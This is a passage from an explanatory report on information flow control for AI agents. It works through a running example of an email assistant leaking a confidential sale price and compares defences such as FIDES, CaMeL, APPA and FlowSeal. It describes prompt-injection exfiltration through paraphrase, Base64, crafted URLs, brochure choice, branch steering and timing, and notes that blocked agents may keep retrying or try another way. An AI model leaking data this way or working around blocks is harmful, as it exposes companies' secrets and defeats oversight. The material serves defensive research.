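| Label on the outgoing item | caught if the email inherits the memo's label | missed | missed |
| Label that keeps the memo from the assistant | prevented | prevented | prevented |

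An administrator who expected the paraphrase could add "forty million" to the keywords, but there are too many other ways to write the number. Encoding is even easier for an attacker. In Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, "$42 million" becomes "JDQyIG1pbGxpb24=". A scanner can decode Base64, but the attacker can ask for a different encoding. Blocking every address that contains an unreadable string would break many ordinary websites, which use such strings to identify pages and visitors.

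Only the control in the last row, blocking the assistant from reading the memo, addresses all three leaks. If the assistant never reads the memo, the price can't influence what it writes or which page it opens. This is much stronger protection than detecting the price on its way out, and it doesn't require knowing how an attacker might disguise it. But the assistant also can't brief the finance director or write to the bank about the sale. The protection fails if nobody labelled the memo, if another document contains the price, or if the rule has a fault like the one in early 2026.

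### Allowing only certain destinations

A domain allowlist blocks every connection to a site that isn't on it. If the network enforces the list, the model can't bypass it, whatever instructions it has read. Such a list would have blocked the attacker's server in ShadowLeak if OpenAI had applied one to the browsing tool. But an allowlist needs maintenance, and it makes the agent less useful for tasks such as researching an unfamiliar market, where no one can list all the necessary sites in advance.

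The list of approved domains guarantees only which sites the assistant can contact, not what happens to data there. Several of the attacks on Microsoft and Anthropic products used approved domains that could relay data or store it under someone else's account. In the sale example, all three leaks would go through even without such a weakness, because the assistant deals with the supplier for its work and the supplier's domain would be on the list.

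Approving whole web addresses is stricter, because the assistant can no longer write its own text into one. It can still leak information through which address it chooses, up to log₂ *n* bits for a choice among *n* addresses. If the supplier has 64 approved pages, planted instructions could match each page to a different price, from 1 to 64 million in whole millions, and a single request would reveal the price. Even with only one approved page, the assistant can answer a yes-or-no question by opening it or not.

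Microsoft warns that an Agent 365 agent isn't told when DLP blocks its action, so its owner has to watch for side effects. An agent that receives only an unexplained failure may keep retrying or try another way to finish the task.

### Switching off outbound tools

Some companies may prefer to block an outbound channel entirely while an agent handles private data. Purview offers a limited version of this with its option to answer without a web search. Bertram (2026) notes in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* that the user still gets an answer from internal content. But the restriction applies only when the prompt matches a rule, so companies can't rely on it when the secret comes from a file.

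A stricter mode would turn off `fetch_url` and `send_email` as soon as the assistant opened the memo. This would stop the second and third leaks, because both work through requests to the supplier's server. The assistant could still draft a reply for the employee to send, so the first leak would happen only if the employee missed the sentence about the sale. The software would also have to block outside links and images in answers, since these can leak data without either tool. A milder version could let the assistant read stored copies of web pages, which would send no request to the supplier, but the delivery terms might be out of date.

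The opposite approach is to cut off untrusted input. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, describes a preview setting that prevents Copilot from using external emails as source material. This would have closed the route by which EchoLeak's instructions arrived. The setting is off by default, and it would hinder an assistant whose job includes answering suppliers. It also wouldn't stop an assistant from disclosing the price when no attacker is involved.

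### Asking a person to approve

Human approval can take purpose into account, unlike a list of domains. An employee who sees "the $42 million sale" in a reply about summer orders can tell it doesn't belong there, even if the supplier is an approved contact. But this only works if the employee can see the complete message and the real recipients, and reads them.

Requiring approval for every tool call is rarely practical. At ten seconds each, 10,000 calls would take almost 28 hours to review. Companies can limit approval to calls that send something outside the company or use a new address, but then no one would review leaks to colleagues. An exemption can also cover an unsafe action, as Copilot Cowork's exemption for emails to the user did.

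People who get frequent requests also learn to approve them without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue. Invariant Labs' remark about users who choose "Always Allow" is a security company's impression, not a measured rate. But it describes a failure that a count of approvals would hide, because a log can show that someone approved every email even if they read none of them.

Paying attention wouldn't be enough to catch the harder cases. If the approval window displayed the whole address, a careful employee might notice "a-little-over-forty-million" at the end, but would probably not recognize the same figure in code. For the third leak, the window would show a request to open a public brochure on a supplier's website. The employee would see no reason to refuse without knowing that the assistant had picked that brochure because of the price.

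## What does taint tracking guarantee in ordinary programs?

Researchers developed information flow control to expose hidden dependences, such as the brochure's dependence on the price. Since the 1970s, they have worked out what it can guarantee for ordinary programs and what its drawbacks are.

### Labels and the join rule

Access controls determine who may open a file, but not what happens to its contents afterwards. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) addresses this by giving each piece of data a label and defining which flows between labels are allowed. When a program combines several inputs, the result's label must be at least as restrictive as every input's label. The least restrictive label that meets this condition is called the join of the input labels.

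Suppose that each label is a set of permitted readers. The chief executive, the finance director and the bank may read the board memo. The finance director, the head of purchasing and the supplier may read a draft supply contract. Data with readers *R₁* may flow to a place with readers *R₂* only if *R₂* ⊆ *R₁*, since otherwise somebody new could read it. The join is therefore the intersection of the two sets:

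{chief executive, finance director, bank} ∩ {finance director, head of purchasing, supplier} = {finance director}

A summary that draws on both documents may go only to the finance director. The bank is allowed to know the price, but the summary could also reveal the contract terms. In Denning's own example, each label is a set of categories, such as medical and financial, and the join of two labels is their union. A report based on both medical and financial records can therefore go only where both categories are allowed.

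Denning shows that under a few reasonable conditions the labels form a lattice, a structure in which every pair of labels has exactly one join. One condition is that if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. This condition lets a checker examine a long program one step at a time, because a series of permitted steps can't produce a forbidden flow.

The same method protects integrity, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. A result computed from both trusted and untrusted text then counts as untrusted.

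Taint tracking labels data by its source, not by its wording. Denning and Denning (1977) point out in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* that an ordinary constant such as 99 carries no information about a secret. Suppose a confidential memo gives a price of 42 million, and an employee sends an unrelated email ordering 42 million screws. A keyword rule for "42 million" would block the email, while a label system would let it through because the number didn't come from the memo. If a program turned the memo's price into "a little over forty million", the new phrase would still carry the memo's label.

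### Flows that copy nothing

The following program does what the planted instructions asked of the assistant in the brochure example:

```
price = read_price()              # secret, in millions
page = "standard"
if price > 40: page = "large"
fetch_url(page)                   # the supplier sees this
```

The flow here is implicit, because the secret price affects only which page the program requests. If the last line were `fetch_url(price)`, the program would send the price itself, which Denning calls an explicit flow.

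Simple taint tracking misses this leak because the program never copies `price` into `page`. Information about the price still leaks if the monitor gives anything assigned inside the `if` the label of the condition. At a price of 42, `page` becomes secret and the monitor blocks the request. At 38, the program skips the assignment, `page` stays public, and the request for the standard brochure goes out. The supplier can tell which side of 40 the price is on by whether a request arrives.

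Denning describes a program by Fenton that defeats these run-time labels without triggering any block. Adapted to the sale, it looks like this:

```
small = False; big = False        # both public
if price <= 40: small = True
if not small: big = True
```

If the price is $42 million, the program skips the assignment on the second line, so `small` stays public and `big` becomes true with a public label. If the price is $38 million, `small` becomes true and secret, so the program skips the last assignment and `big` stays false and public. In both cases, `big` records whether the price exceeds $40 million, and anyone can read it because it is labeled public.

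### Noninterference

A definition of security has to rule out such programs without listing every trick. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed one based on what an outsider can see. They model a system as a machine that receives commands from users. Let out*ᵤ*(*w*) be what user *u* sees after a sequence of commands *w*, and let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence without the commands from a group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *G′* if

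out*ᵤ*(*w*) = out*ᵤ*(*p*(*w*)) for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*.

For programs, researchers usually vary the secret inputs instead of deleting commands. Write *s₁* ~ *s₂* if two inputs differ only in their secrets, and *C*(*s*) for what an outsider observes when program *C* runs on input *s*. In the simplest case, the condition that Sabelfeld and Myers give becomes:

if *s₁* ~ *s₂*, then *C*(*s₁*) = *C*(*s₂*), for all inputs *s₁* and *s₂*.

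The brochure program fails this test because prices of 38 and 42 produce different requests. Comparing 42 with 45 would not have revealed the problem, since both lead to the large-account brochure. If the price is a whole number of millions from 1 to 64, running the program once with each of the 64 prices would show whether the request depends on the price. Testing a program that also read emails would take 64 runs for every possible email.

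### Why one run can't settle it

Suppose a log records that the price was 42 and that the program opened the large-account brochure. The program above would produce this log, but so would a program that opens that brochure whatever the price. Only the first leaks information about the price, and the log can't show which one ran.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) formally distinguishes trace properties, which each run passes or fails on its own, from hyperproperties, which are conditions on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty. For a deterministic program, two runs can be enough to refute it, but a pair of runs with matching public outputs doesn't prove it.

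For a program that makes random choices, as language models usually do, a convincing test has to compare the probabilities of outputs, not only which outputs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a definition based only on possible outputs. But if it picks each of the three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret bit with probability 2/3.

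A monitor that sees only one run can still enforce noninterference by applying a stricter rule. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a ban on writing to the network after reading a file, which is a trace property. Nothing the program sends before reading the file can depend on its contents, and afterwards the program sends nothing. Switching off the assistant's outbound tools once it opens the memo works the same way. However, the rule also blocks every harmless message after that point.

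A compiler can be more permissive because it examines both branches of an `if`, including the one a given run skips. In the type system Sabelfeld and Myers present, each variable has a fixed label, and a branch that depends on a secret may not assign to a public variable. The compiler rejects the brochure program before it runs, because the third line breaks this rule if `page` is public, and the program may not send `page` to the supplier if it is secret. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Volpano and colleagues with proving that every program accepted under such rules satisfies noninterference.

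The rules also reject some safe programs. If the third line set `page` to "standard" again, the price would make no difference, but the compiler would still reject the program. Denning and Denning show that some imprecision is unavoidable, because a perfect checker would have to solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether an arbitrary computation ever finishes.

### What TaintDroid gives up

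Dynamic taint tracking works on existing software, whereas type systems require programmers to write code with labels in mind. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) demonstrated the technique with *TaintDroid*, a modified version of Android. TaintDroid marks data from sources such as the GPS receiver and the address book, carries the marks through variables, files and messages between apps, and logs any marked data that reaches the network.

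In a test of 30 popular apps, TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions. Enck and colleagues judged 37 to be clearly legitimate, such as sending a location to fetch a map, and the other 68 to be potential misuse. Fifteen apps sent users' locations to advertising servers, four of them in a binary format that a text search for coordinates would miss. Tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14%. Enck (2014) reports a 32% slowdown on a later version of Android that compiles apps as they run.

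TaintDroid does not track implicit flows, so it would miss the brochure program. Enck concedes that a malicious app could leak data through such flows, and says that tracking them fully in existing apps would mark far too much data and cause false alerts. The 2010 paper argues that evading the tracker this way is a sign of malice, which other kinds of analysis might detect. That is less reassuring for an agent, because a sentence in a supplier's message may be enough to cause an implicit flow in the email assistant, whereas an app's developer has to write the branch into its code.

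The tracker also can't follow data through code it doesn't control. TaintDroid follows variables inside Android's interpreter, but native code runs outside it. Enck and colleagues therefore allowed apps to load only the native libraries that came with the phone, and updated the marks after each call to those libraries. In a survey from mid-2010, about 5% of popular free apps included native libraries of their own. TaintDroid also loses track of data that leaves the phone and comes back in a network reply. An agent's tracker would likewise lose track of data that passes through remote tools, such as the email package that secretly copied messages to its author.

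Taint tracking marks values, so it can't detect information leaked through the time at which a program sends them. Sabelfeld and Myers list timing among the covert channels, which carry information through mechanisms meant for something else. Other covert channels include whether a program finishes, whether it runs out of memory, and how much power it uses. Which channels matter depends on the observer. Power use is a serious concern for a smart card in an untrusted terminal, but a supplier reading a server log can't measure it.

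### Label creep and declassification

A taint tracker can handle implicit flows safely at run time by treating everything a program does after branching on a secret as secret. Labels then tend to become increasingly restrictive, which Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep. After the brochure program tested the price, even a request for a weather forecast would count as confidential.

TaintDroid had a related problem even though it didn't track branches. One of its sources was a subscriber number that includes codes for the user's country and network. Android uses those codes as routine settings, so the mark spread to everything in the messages that contained them, and Enck and colleagues had to disable this source for their tests.

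A compiler can avoid some label creep. The code after an `if` runs no matter which branch the program took, so a new assignment there doesn't have to inherit the secret label. But more precise tracking doesn't help when a message depends on a secret and the company wants to send it anyway. For instance, the finance director may want to send the bank a summary of the memo and the contract, even though the join of their labels excludes the bank.

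Declassification is a deliberate, authorized exception to the rule. Even a password check needs one, because a refusal reveals that the guess was wrong. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify such exceptions by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the program it happens, and when.

A policy that answers only one of these questions can fail. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal up to four digits of a card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose different digits each time, a few purchases reveal the whole number. The company might also let the supplier learn whether the sale exceeds $40 million. The supplier must then be unable to distinguish between two prices on the same side of $40 million. But if the supplier can choose a new threshold each time, it can find the exact price by asking repeatedly.

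### Counting leaked bits

Noninterference treats a one-bit leak and a full copy of the memo alike, as violations. Quantitative information flow measures how much gets out. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If the supplier considers all 64 prices equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Course slides from Aarhus University (2025) define leakage as the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains. For a deterministic program whose only input is the secret, this equals the entropy of its output. Of the 64 prices, 24 exceed 40, so the brochure program leaks

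−(24/64) log₂(24/64) − (40/64) log₂(40/64) ≈ 0.95 bits,

and about 5.05 bits of uncertainty remain. Noninterference is the special case in which the leakage is zero, as *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) notes.

This average can hide a serious risk. Consider a program that sends the exact price if it is a multiple of 8 and the word "other" if it isn't. By the same formula it leaks about 0.92 bits, slightly less than the brochure program. But a supplier who sees its output and has one guess at the price would be right 14% of the time (9/64), compared with 3% (2/64) after seeing which brochure the brochure program opened. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, suggested measuring min-entropy leakage, the logarithm of the factor by which the chance of a correct guess increases. Without any leak that chance is 1/64, so the brochure program leaks log₂ 2 = 1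 bit and the multiple-of-8 program leaks log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits.

Both measures depend on what the supplier believed beforehand, which the company may not know. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) also defines a program's capacity, the most it can leak under any prior beliefs. For one choice between two pages, the capacity is at most one bit. Exact leakage is hard to compute for complicated programs, but this limit follows from counting the outputs the supplier can tell apart.

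The number of leaked bits still doesn't measure harm. Whether the company plans a sale at all is a single bit, but the supplier may value it more than the exact price.

### A guarantee for the assistant

For the email assistant, noninterference would mean that changing only the price in the memo doesn't change the emails and web requests the supplier sees. This would have to hold for every user request and every email the supplier might send. It would also depend on assumptions, for example that the memo is labeled correctly, that every tool call passes through the monitor, and that the supplier can't measure timing. Any declassification would be a stated exception to the guarantee.

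Designers of agent systems have tried to enforce parts of this guarantee with labels outside the model. To replace taint tracking, a signal from inside the model would have to support a claim about all runs, under stated assumptions and against a stated observer. Catching every leak in a thousand test runs would be good evidence about similar runs, but it would not rule out a leak when the agent processes the next supplier's email.

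## How can labels be enforced around a language model?

Anything in a language model's context can affect anything it writes, so a monitor that must never miss a leak has to assume that everything in the context affects every output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system built on this assumption. FIDES tracks labels and checks them in ordinary code outside the model.

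### One label for the whole context

In the simplest version, every message in the context has a label that records who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. The context's label combines these, so only people who may read every message may read the context, and the context is trusted only if every message is. Whatever the model writes next gets the same label, including any tool name and arguments. Before running a tool call, the surrounding software checks these labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted could have influenced it, and the second allows data to leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

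Suppose the finance director is using the assistant in the sale example. The chief executive, the finance director and the bank may read the board memo.

| Step | Who may read the context | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director asks for a reply to the supplier | anyone | yes |
| The assistant reads the supplier's email | finance director, supplier | no |
| The assistant reads the board memo | finance director | no |

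The assistant now drafts an email mentioning "the $42 million sale". The software blocks the email because the supplier isn't a permitted reader. The policy applies whatever the wording. It would also block the web address ending in "a-little-over-forty-million" and the request for the large-account brochure, because the model wrote both after reading the memo.

If the draft says only that orders will pause until summer, it still has the same label, so the software blocks it too. The software would even block an email to the bank about the price, because the bank isn't allowed to read the supplier's email. If the assistant had answered the supplier before opening the memo, the reply would have gone out. This problem is called label creep, and it starts as soon as the agent opens one confidential file.

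Dividing the work among several agents limits the spread of confidential labels, since one agent's label doesn't automatically restrict the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with random tasks and no language model. Using more agents reduced the share of calls with a confidential label, as did giving only a few agents the sensitive tools. Passing everything through a central agent increased that share, by about 5 percentage points in one test, because that agent collected all the other agents' labels. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to declassify data.

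### Keeping data from the planning model

The full version of FIDES hides data from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns something that would tighten the context's label, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#memo`. If the model uses that name in a later call, the software fills in the content, with its original label, and checks the policy. The finance director could have the assistant call `send_email(bank, #memo)`, which the policy allows. The planning model would never have read the memo, so it could still answer the supplier afterwards.

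Many tasks require a model to read the data, and for these FIDES uses a second, isolated model with no tools, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. If the isolated model summarizes an email, for example, the software puts the summary in a new variable whose label reflects everything the model read. Instructions planted in the email can still make the summary wrong, but they can't make the isolated model call a tool.

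Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what a variable contains. The model can open the variable, in which case its context takes on the variable's label. Or it can send the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the supplier is asking for a meeting. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an attack, so a policy may accept it even though it came from untrusted text.

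Releasing confidential data this way is riskier because several answers together can reveal an exact price. FIDES labels record the type of answer, and two yes-or-no answers combined get the same type as one. A policy that released such answers would therefore need a separate limit on the number of questions.

### Writing the program first

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) has a model plan the whole task before any outside text arrives. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, this model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second, isolated model extracts information from untrusted text, and the interpreter tags each resulting value with its sources and permitted readers.

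If the finance director asks for a budget note and a reply to the supplier, the program might look like this:

```
memo = read_file("board_memo")
note = isolated_model("Summarize the effect on the budget", memo)
send_email(finance_director, note)
send_email(supplier, "Orders will pause until summer.")
```

The reply to the supplier can go out because its text was in the program before anything read the memo. If the last line sent `note` instead, the interpreter would find that the supplier isn't among the permitted readers of `note`. *SPA* (2026) contrasts CaMeL, which attaches tags to individual values, with FIDES, which keeps a label for the planner's whole context.

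Planted instructions can't add a step to a finished program, but they may influence which steps run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker changes what the agent observes so that a legitimate program takes the branch the attacker wants.

A program can also leak a secret through which branch it takes. In a CaMeL version of the brochure program, the model would write both addresses in advance, so neither would contain data from the memo. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags that follow data but not control flow are insufficient for some programs. TaintDroid's tags also didn't follow control flow.

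A formal proof can cover such cases if the language is simple enough. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small language for agents with labels and models CaMeL's design in it. It also proves a noninterference theorem, which means that changing untrusted data can't change any value the program recognizes as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists a machine-checked proof for CaMeL as future work.

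An agent can't plan everything in advance when the data contains its instructions, as when a user asks it to do whatever is on a to-do list. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets the model write programs as it goes, in Haskell, a language whose types can express what a program may do with files, networks and labelled data. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it doesn't satisfy the policy. A program can show the model a result and have it write another program, which must satisfy the same policy or a stricter one. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more tasks than CaMeL on AgentDojo, a common test of agents under attack.

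### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks that can be planted in the data. Costa and colleagues used it to compare an agent without label checks, one using the simple rule with one label for the context, and one using FIDES. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed with OpenAI's o1 model when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
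|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 70% | 82% | 96% | 88% |
| One label for the context | 48% | 75% | 38% | 17% |
| FIDES | 65% | 68% | 56% | 54% |

Average task completion across the four settings falls from 84% to 44% under the simple rule and recovers to 61% with FIDES. The losses are largest in banking and Slack, where more than 40% of tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do, compared with 5% in office work. Many of the failures are intentional. For example, a request to pay a bill by following instructions in an untrusted file looks much like an attack.

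In attack tests with the older GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the agent without checks and none succeeded against FIDES. AgentDojo had counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded them because the policy had either stopped or permitted the action. When they switched off the policy check but kept the variables, 21 attacks succeeded, because the model could open a variable and then act on what it read. The security therefore comes from the check, and the variables mainly keep the agent useful.

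In these tests, FIDES hid only untrusted data, and confidential files entered the context directly. The results are better evidence about injection than about how well an agent works when its confidential files are in variables.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that systems such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The loss is smaller with better models. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at using variables.

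AgentDojo is now too easy a test of security. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left it out because frontier models resist its attacks without any defence. A score of zero successful attacks therefore no longer distinguishes a strong defence from none, so the case for label checks has to be based on how they work.

### Asking for fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing FIDES with an agent that acts freely, because products without FIDES's guarantees in practice ask a person to approve each consequential action. These requests take people's time, so a fairer comparison also counts them. The next table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that four agents, using OpenAI's o3-mini, completed without asking anyone.

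| Agent | Completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| One label for the context, asks if the policy objects | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asks if the policy objects | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia is their own design, built on FIDES. It gives the model the labels and policies that apply, so the model can plan around them, and requires it to justify opening a variable. With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

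Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, that is, declare it trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement also covers anything hidden in the email, so a careless endorsement can do more harm than a careless approval. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people judge correctly, and they count approvals only on tasks the agent completed.

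Prudentia deliberately has no equivalent for confidentiality, because whether it is right to release private data depends on the situation. Instead, it asks for approval of each message. In the sale example, the finance director could approve the sentence about summer orders without making the memo's contents available for anything else.

### Recovering from a blocked call

An agent whose call is refused also needs to know what would resolve the refusal. APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, searches for permitted ways forward and reports them to the agent. They prove that reading more data never unblocks a message, because each new item can only make the label more restrictive. Permission for that exact call can help, as can approved software that transforms the data, for instance by removing the figures.

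APPA can also prevent the problem by letting the assistant start a child branch, a temporary copy of itself with the same label, before opening the memo. The child reads the memo, briefs the finance director and ends, so the original assistant can still answer the supplier. If the child has to report back, it can return a value in a form fixed in advance, such as a number within a range or an item from a list. That value stays confidential unless the company's rules release it, since even a single number could be the price.

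Some tools read data and send it in the same call. A test tool in the study, for example, reads a confidential ledger and emails it. Checking only what the agent has already read would allow this call, because the ledger isn't in the context yet. APPA adds the label of the data the tool is about to read, then checks the recipient.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models from 2026 on two benchmarks. On AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks with attacks, APPA completed between 64% and 77% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 720 test runs. On Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office scenarios, it completed 535 of 600 runs, again with no successful attack. With one of the models, removing the suggested ways forward cut completion from 88% to 35%, and removing child branches cut it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded after either change, so these recovery features help APPA complete tasks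 but don't explain its security.

Two FIDES configurations completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. These results are weak evidence against FIDES because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote policies for both configurations that left out rules Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and required approvals. The same labels might have performed much better with more complete policies.

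### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) show in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* why enforcement shouldn't depend on the model's judgment. They attacked agents protected only by instructions about when to ask for consent. In one attack, an outsider asks the agent to tidy a shared page that mixes true and false statements about a patient. The agent deletes the false ones, and the remaining statements reveal the diagnosis. This is an implicit flow, like the choice of brochure, because the agent has written nothing confidential. The attack extracted 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent with elaborate consent rules.

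FlowSeal uses code to intercept every tool call. It records which protected records the agent has read and checks each attempt to write to other people or share data with them. With FlowSeal in place, the same attack extracted 2.3% of the items, and no attack in the main tests extracted more than 3.3%. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a smaller trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was zero with FlowSeal and 34.7% with another defence.

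Labels account for only part of this result. Once an agent has read a protected record, everything it writes is restricted, and the labels alone would block any message to an unfamiliar recipient. FlowSeal uses a separate language model to compare the message with the protected records and classify it as "safe" or "blocked". When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with an automatic "blocked", the agent completed none of the harmless tasks in a test where the data's owners ignored all requests for consent. When they used an automatic "safe" instead, an attack that disguises the request as shared editing extracted 24.9% of the items.

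The separate model thus makes the key decision in the sale example, which is whether a reply is harmless or gives away the price. It is harder to manipulate because it never sees the conversation, but it can make mistakes. Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as its main weakness, and their security theorem does not cover its errors.

They also claim, contrary to the algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, that the language model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES. In that algorithm, the model proposes a call, and the loop around it evaluates the policy and runs the call only if the policy allows it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which presents the version of FIDES released to developers, describes the same division of work. The model decides whether to open a variable, but opening one only tightens the context's label. FlowSeal's final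 decision depends more on a model than FIDES's does.

Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, so its resistance to their attacks is unknown, but it would depend on the policy. In the AgentDojo tests, the policy for emails let an agent send confidential data to someone not on the list of readers if the context contained nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues assume that such a release is intentional, since no attacker could have caused it. But an agent can also disclose data by mistake. If the supplier's email stayed in a variable while the assistant read the memo, this policy would let "the $42 million sale" go to the supplier. Stopping that leak would require enforcing the list of readers in every context, which would also block more of the finance director's legitimate messages.

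### Who writes the labels and who can make exceptions

An email already contains some of the information needed to label it. Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an assistant that reads two emails sent to Alex: a preview of sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't authorized to see the figures. Only Alex may read both emails, so the assistant can't answer Marco without approval. It could answer him without approval if Priya had copied him on the preview.

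Someone has to write rules for labeling other sources. GitHub's server for agents can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. The rule for private repositories is an approximation, because an employee might paste a stranger's text into one. For tools that supply no labels, Microsoft has published a gateway that can add them. To use it, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that computes the output's labels, and choose or write a policy.

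Some data will probably go unlabelled, so it matters how a system treats it. Microsoft's release of FIDES, which is still experimental, treats unlabelled data as trusted and public. If nobody labelled the tool that opens the board memo, the agent could send the price to anyone. APPA treats missing labels as unknown, and blocks a message if the decision depends on a label it can't establish. This is safer, but developers have more to do before the agent is useful. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default.

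The systems also differ in who may declassify data. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages allows any release decided in a trusted context. Otherwise, the user must approve the message if some members of the channel aren't permitted readers. FlowSeal lets the owner of a record authorize its release to a particular recipient. In APPA, a company registers authorities in advance and limits what each can approve. An authority may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. Each approval covers one exact call, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless email and then change the text.

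### What the checks guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Consider a particular sequence of tool calls that the agent might make. Let *g* be the combined effect of those calls on stored data, and let *d₁* ~ *d₂* mean that two starting states differ only in their secrets. The property requires:

if *d₁* ~ *d₂*, then *g*(*d₁*) ~ *g*(*d₂*).

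The same calls therefore have the same public effects whatever the secrets are. Unlike noninterference, this guarantee doesn't cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of calls. For example, opening the large-account brochure has the same effect whatever the price is, and so does opening the standard one. Both sequences pass even if the price determined which brochure the agent opened.

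Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would rule out almost any public action after the agent has read a secret. Without exceptions in its policy, the simple rule blocks those actions, so it stopped both the brochure request and the harmless reply. If the company relaxes the rule, the leak can return. For example, if the policy lets the planning model check whether the price exceeds $40 million and treats the result as public, the model's choice of brochure can reveal that result.

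The guarantee holds even if planted text completely deceives the planning model, because the code doesn't rely on the model's judgment. It does rely on several other things:

- **Correct labels.** If the memo's label lists the supplier as a reader, the software will let the price through.
- **A correct policy.** Lists of readers don't take the purpose of a message into account.
- **A genuine request.** FIDES treats the user's message as trusted, but in SearchLeak and CoSnitch that message came from an attacker.
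- **Honest tools.** A check before the call can't detect copies that a tool makes afterwards, as postmark-mcp did.
- **Coverage of every exit.** By default, FIDES checks tool calls and not the answer shown to the user, where EchoLeak hid its image link. Developers can add a check there. The experimental version in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool doesn't yet cover every tool.

The checks also don't ensure that the agent's answers are correct. In one AgentDojo attack, planted text makes the assistant recommend a particular place to visit. FIDES allows this because the attack changes only the wording of an answer and reveals nothing confidential.

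Side channels also remain. Costa and colleagues exclude timing, the length of network packets and the order of tool calls from their guarantee. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude covert timing channels, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that timing can still leak information in systems with strong controls on data. Human approval could itself create a timing channel. If replies to the supplier normally arrive within seconds but wait an hour for the finance director whenever the assistant has read something confidential, the supplier can infer from the delay that it has.

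## Can one tell from outside the model which data shaped a tool call?

A label that covers the model's whole context is safe, because any token in the context may influence any later one, but it is often stricter than necessary. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary programs that insert values into a prompt and use the model's output. In code from 2,103 groups of related repositories, a panel of three language models judged that 12–14% of the inserted values had no visible effect on the output. The unused share may well be larger in an agent's context, which can hold dozens of tool results. To give a tool call a narrower label, a monitor needs evidence about which data the model used.

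That evidence is easiest to find when the model copies text. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) classifies outputs by how much of an input they preserve, from a verbatim copy through rewriting and summary to a bare decision. In the sale example, "$42 million" is a copy, "a-little-over-forty-million" is a rewriting, and opening the large-account brochure is a decision. Comparing the output with the input can reveal the copy and perhaps the rewriting. A monitor can detect the decision only by working out what the model would have done with different data.

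### Answering again without the memo

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for a smaller set of documents that would have been enough to produce the model's output. For example, if the assistant has read the board memo and the supplier's email and then drafts a reply to the supplier, one can check whether the email alone would have been enough to produce that reply.

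1. The software sets aside every document that the supplier may not read, which here means the memo.
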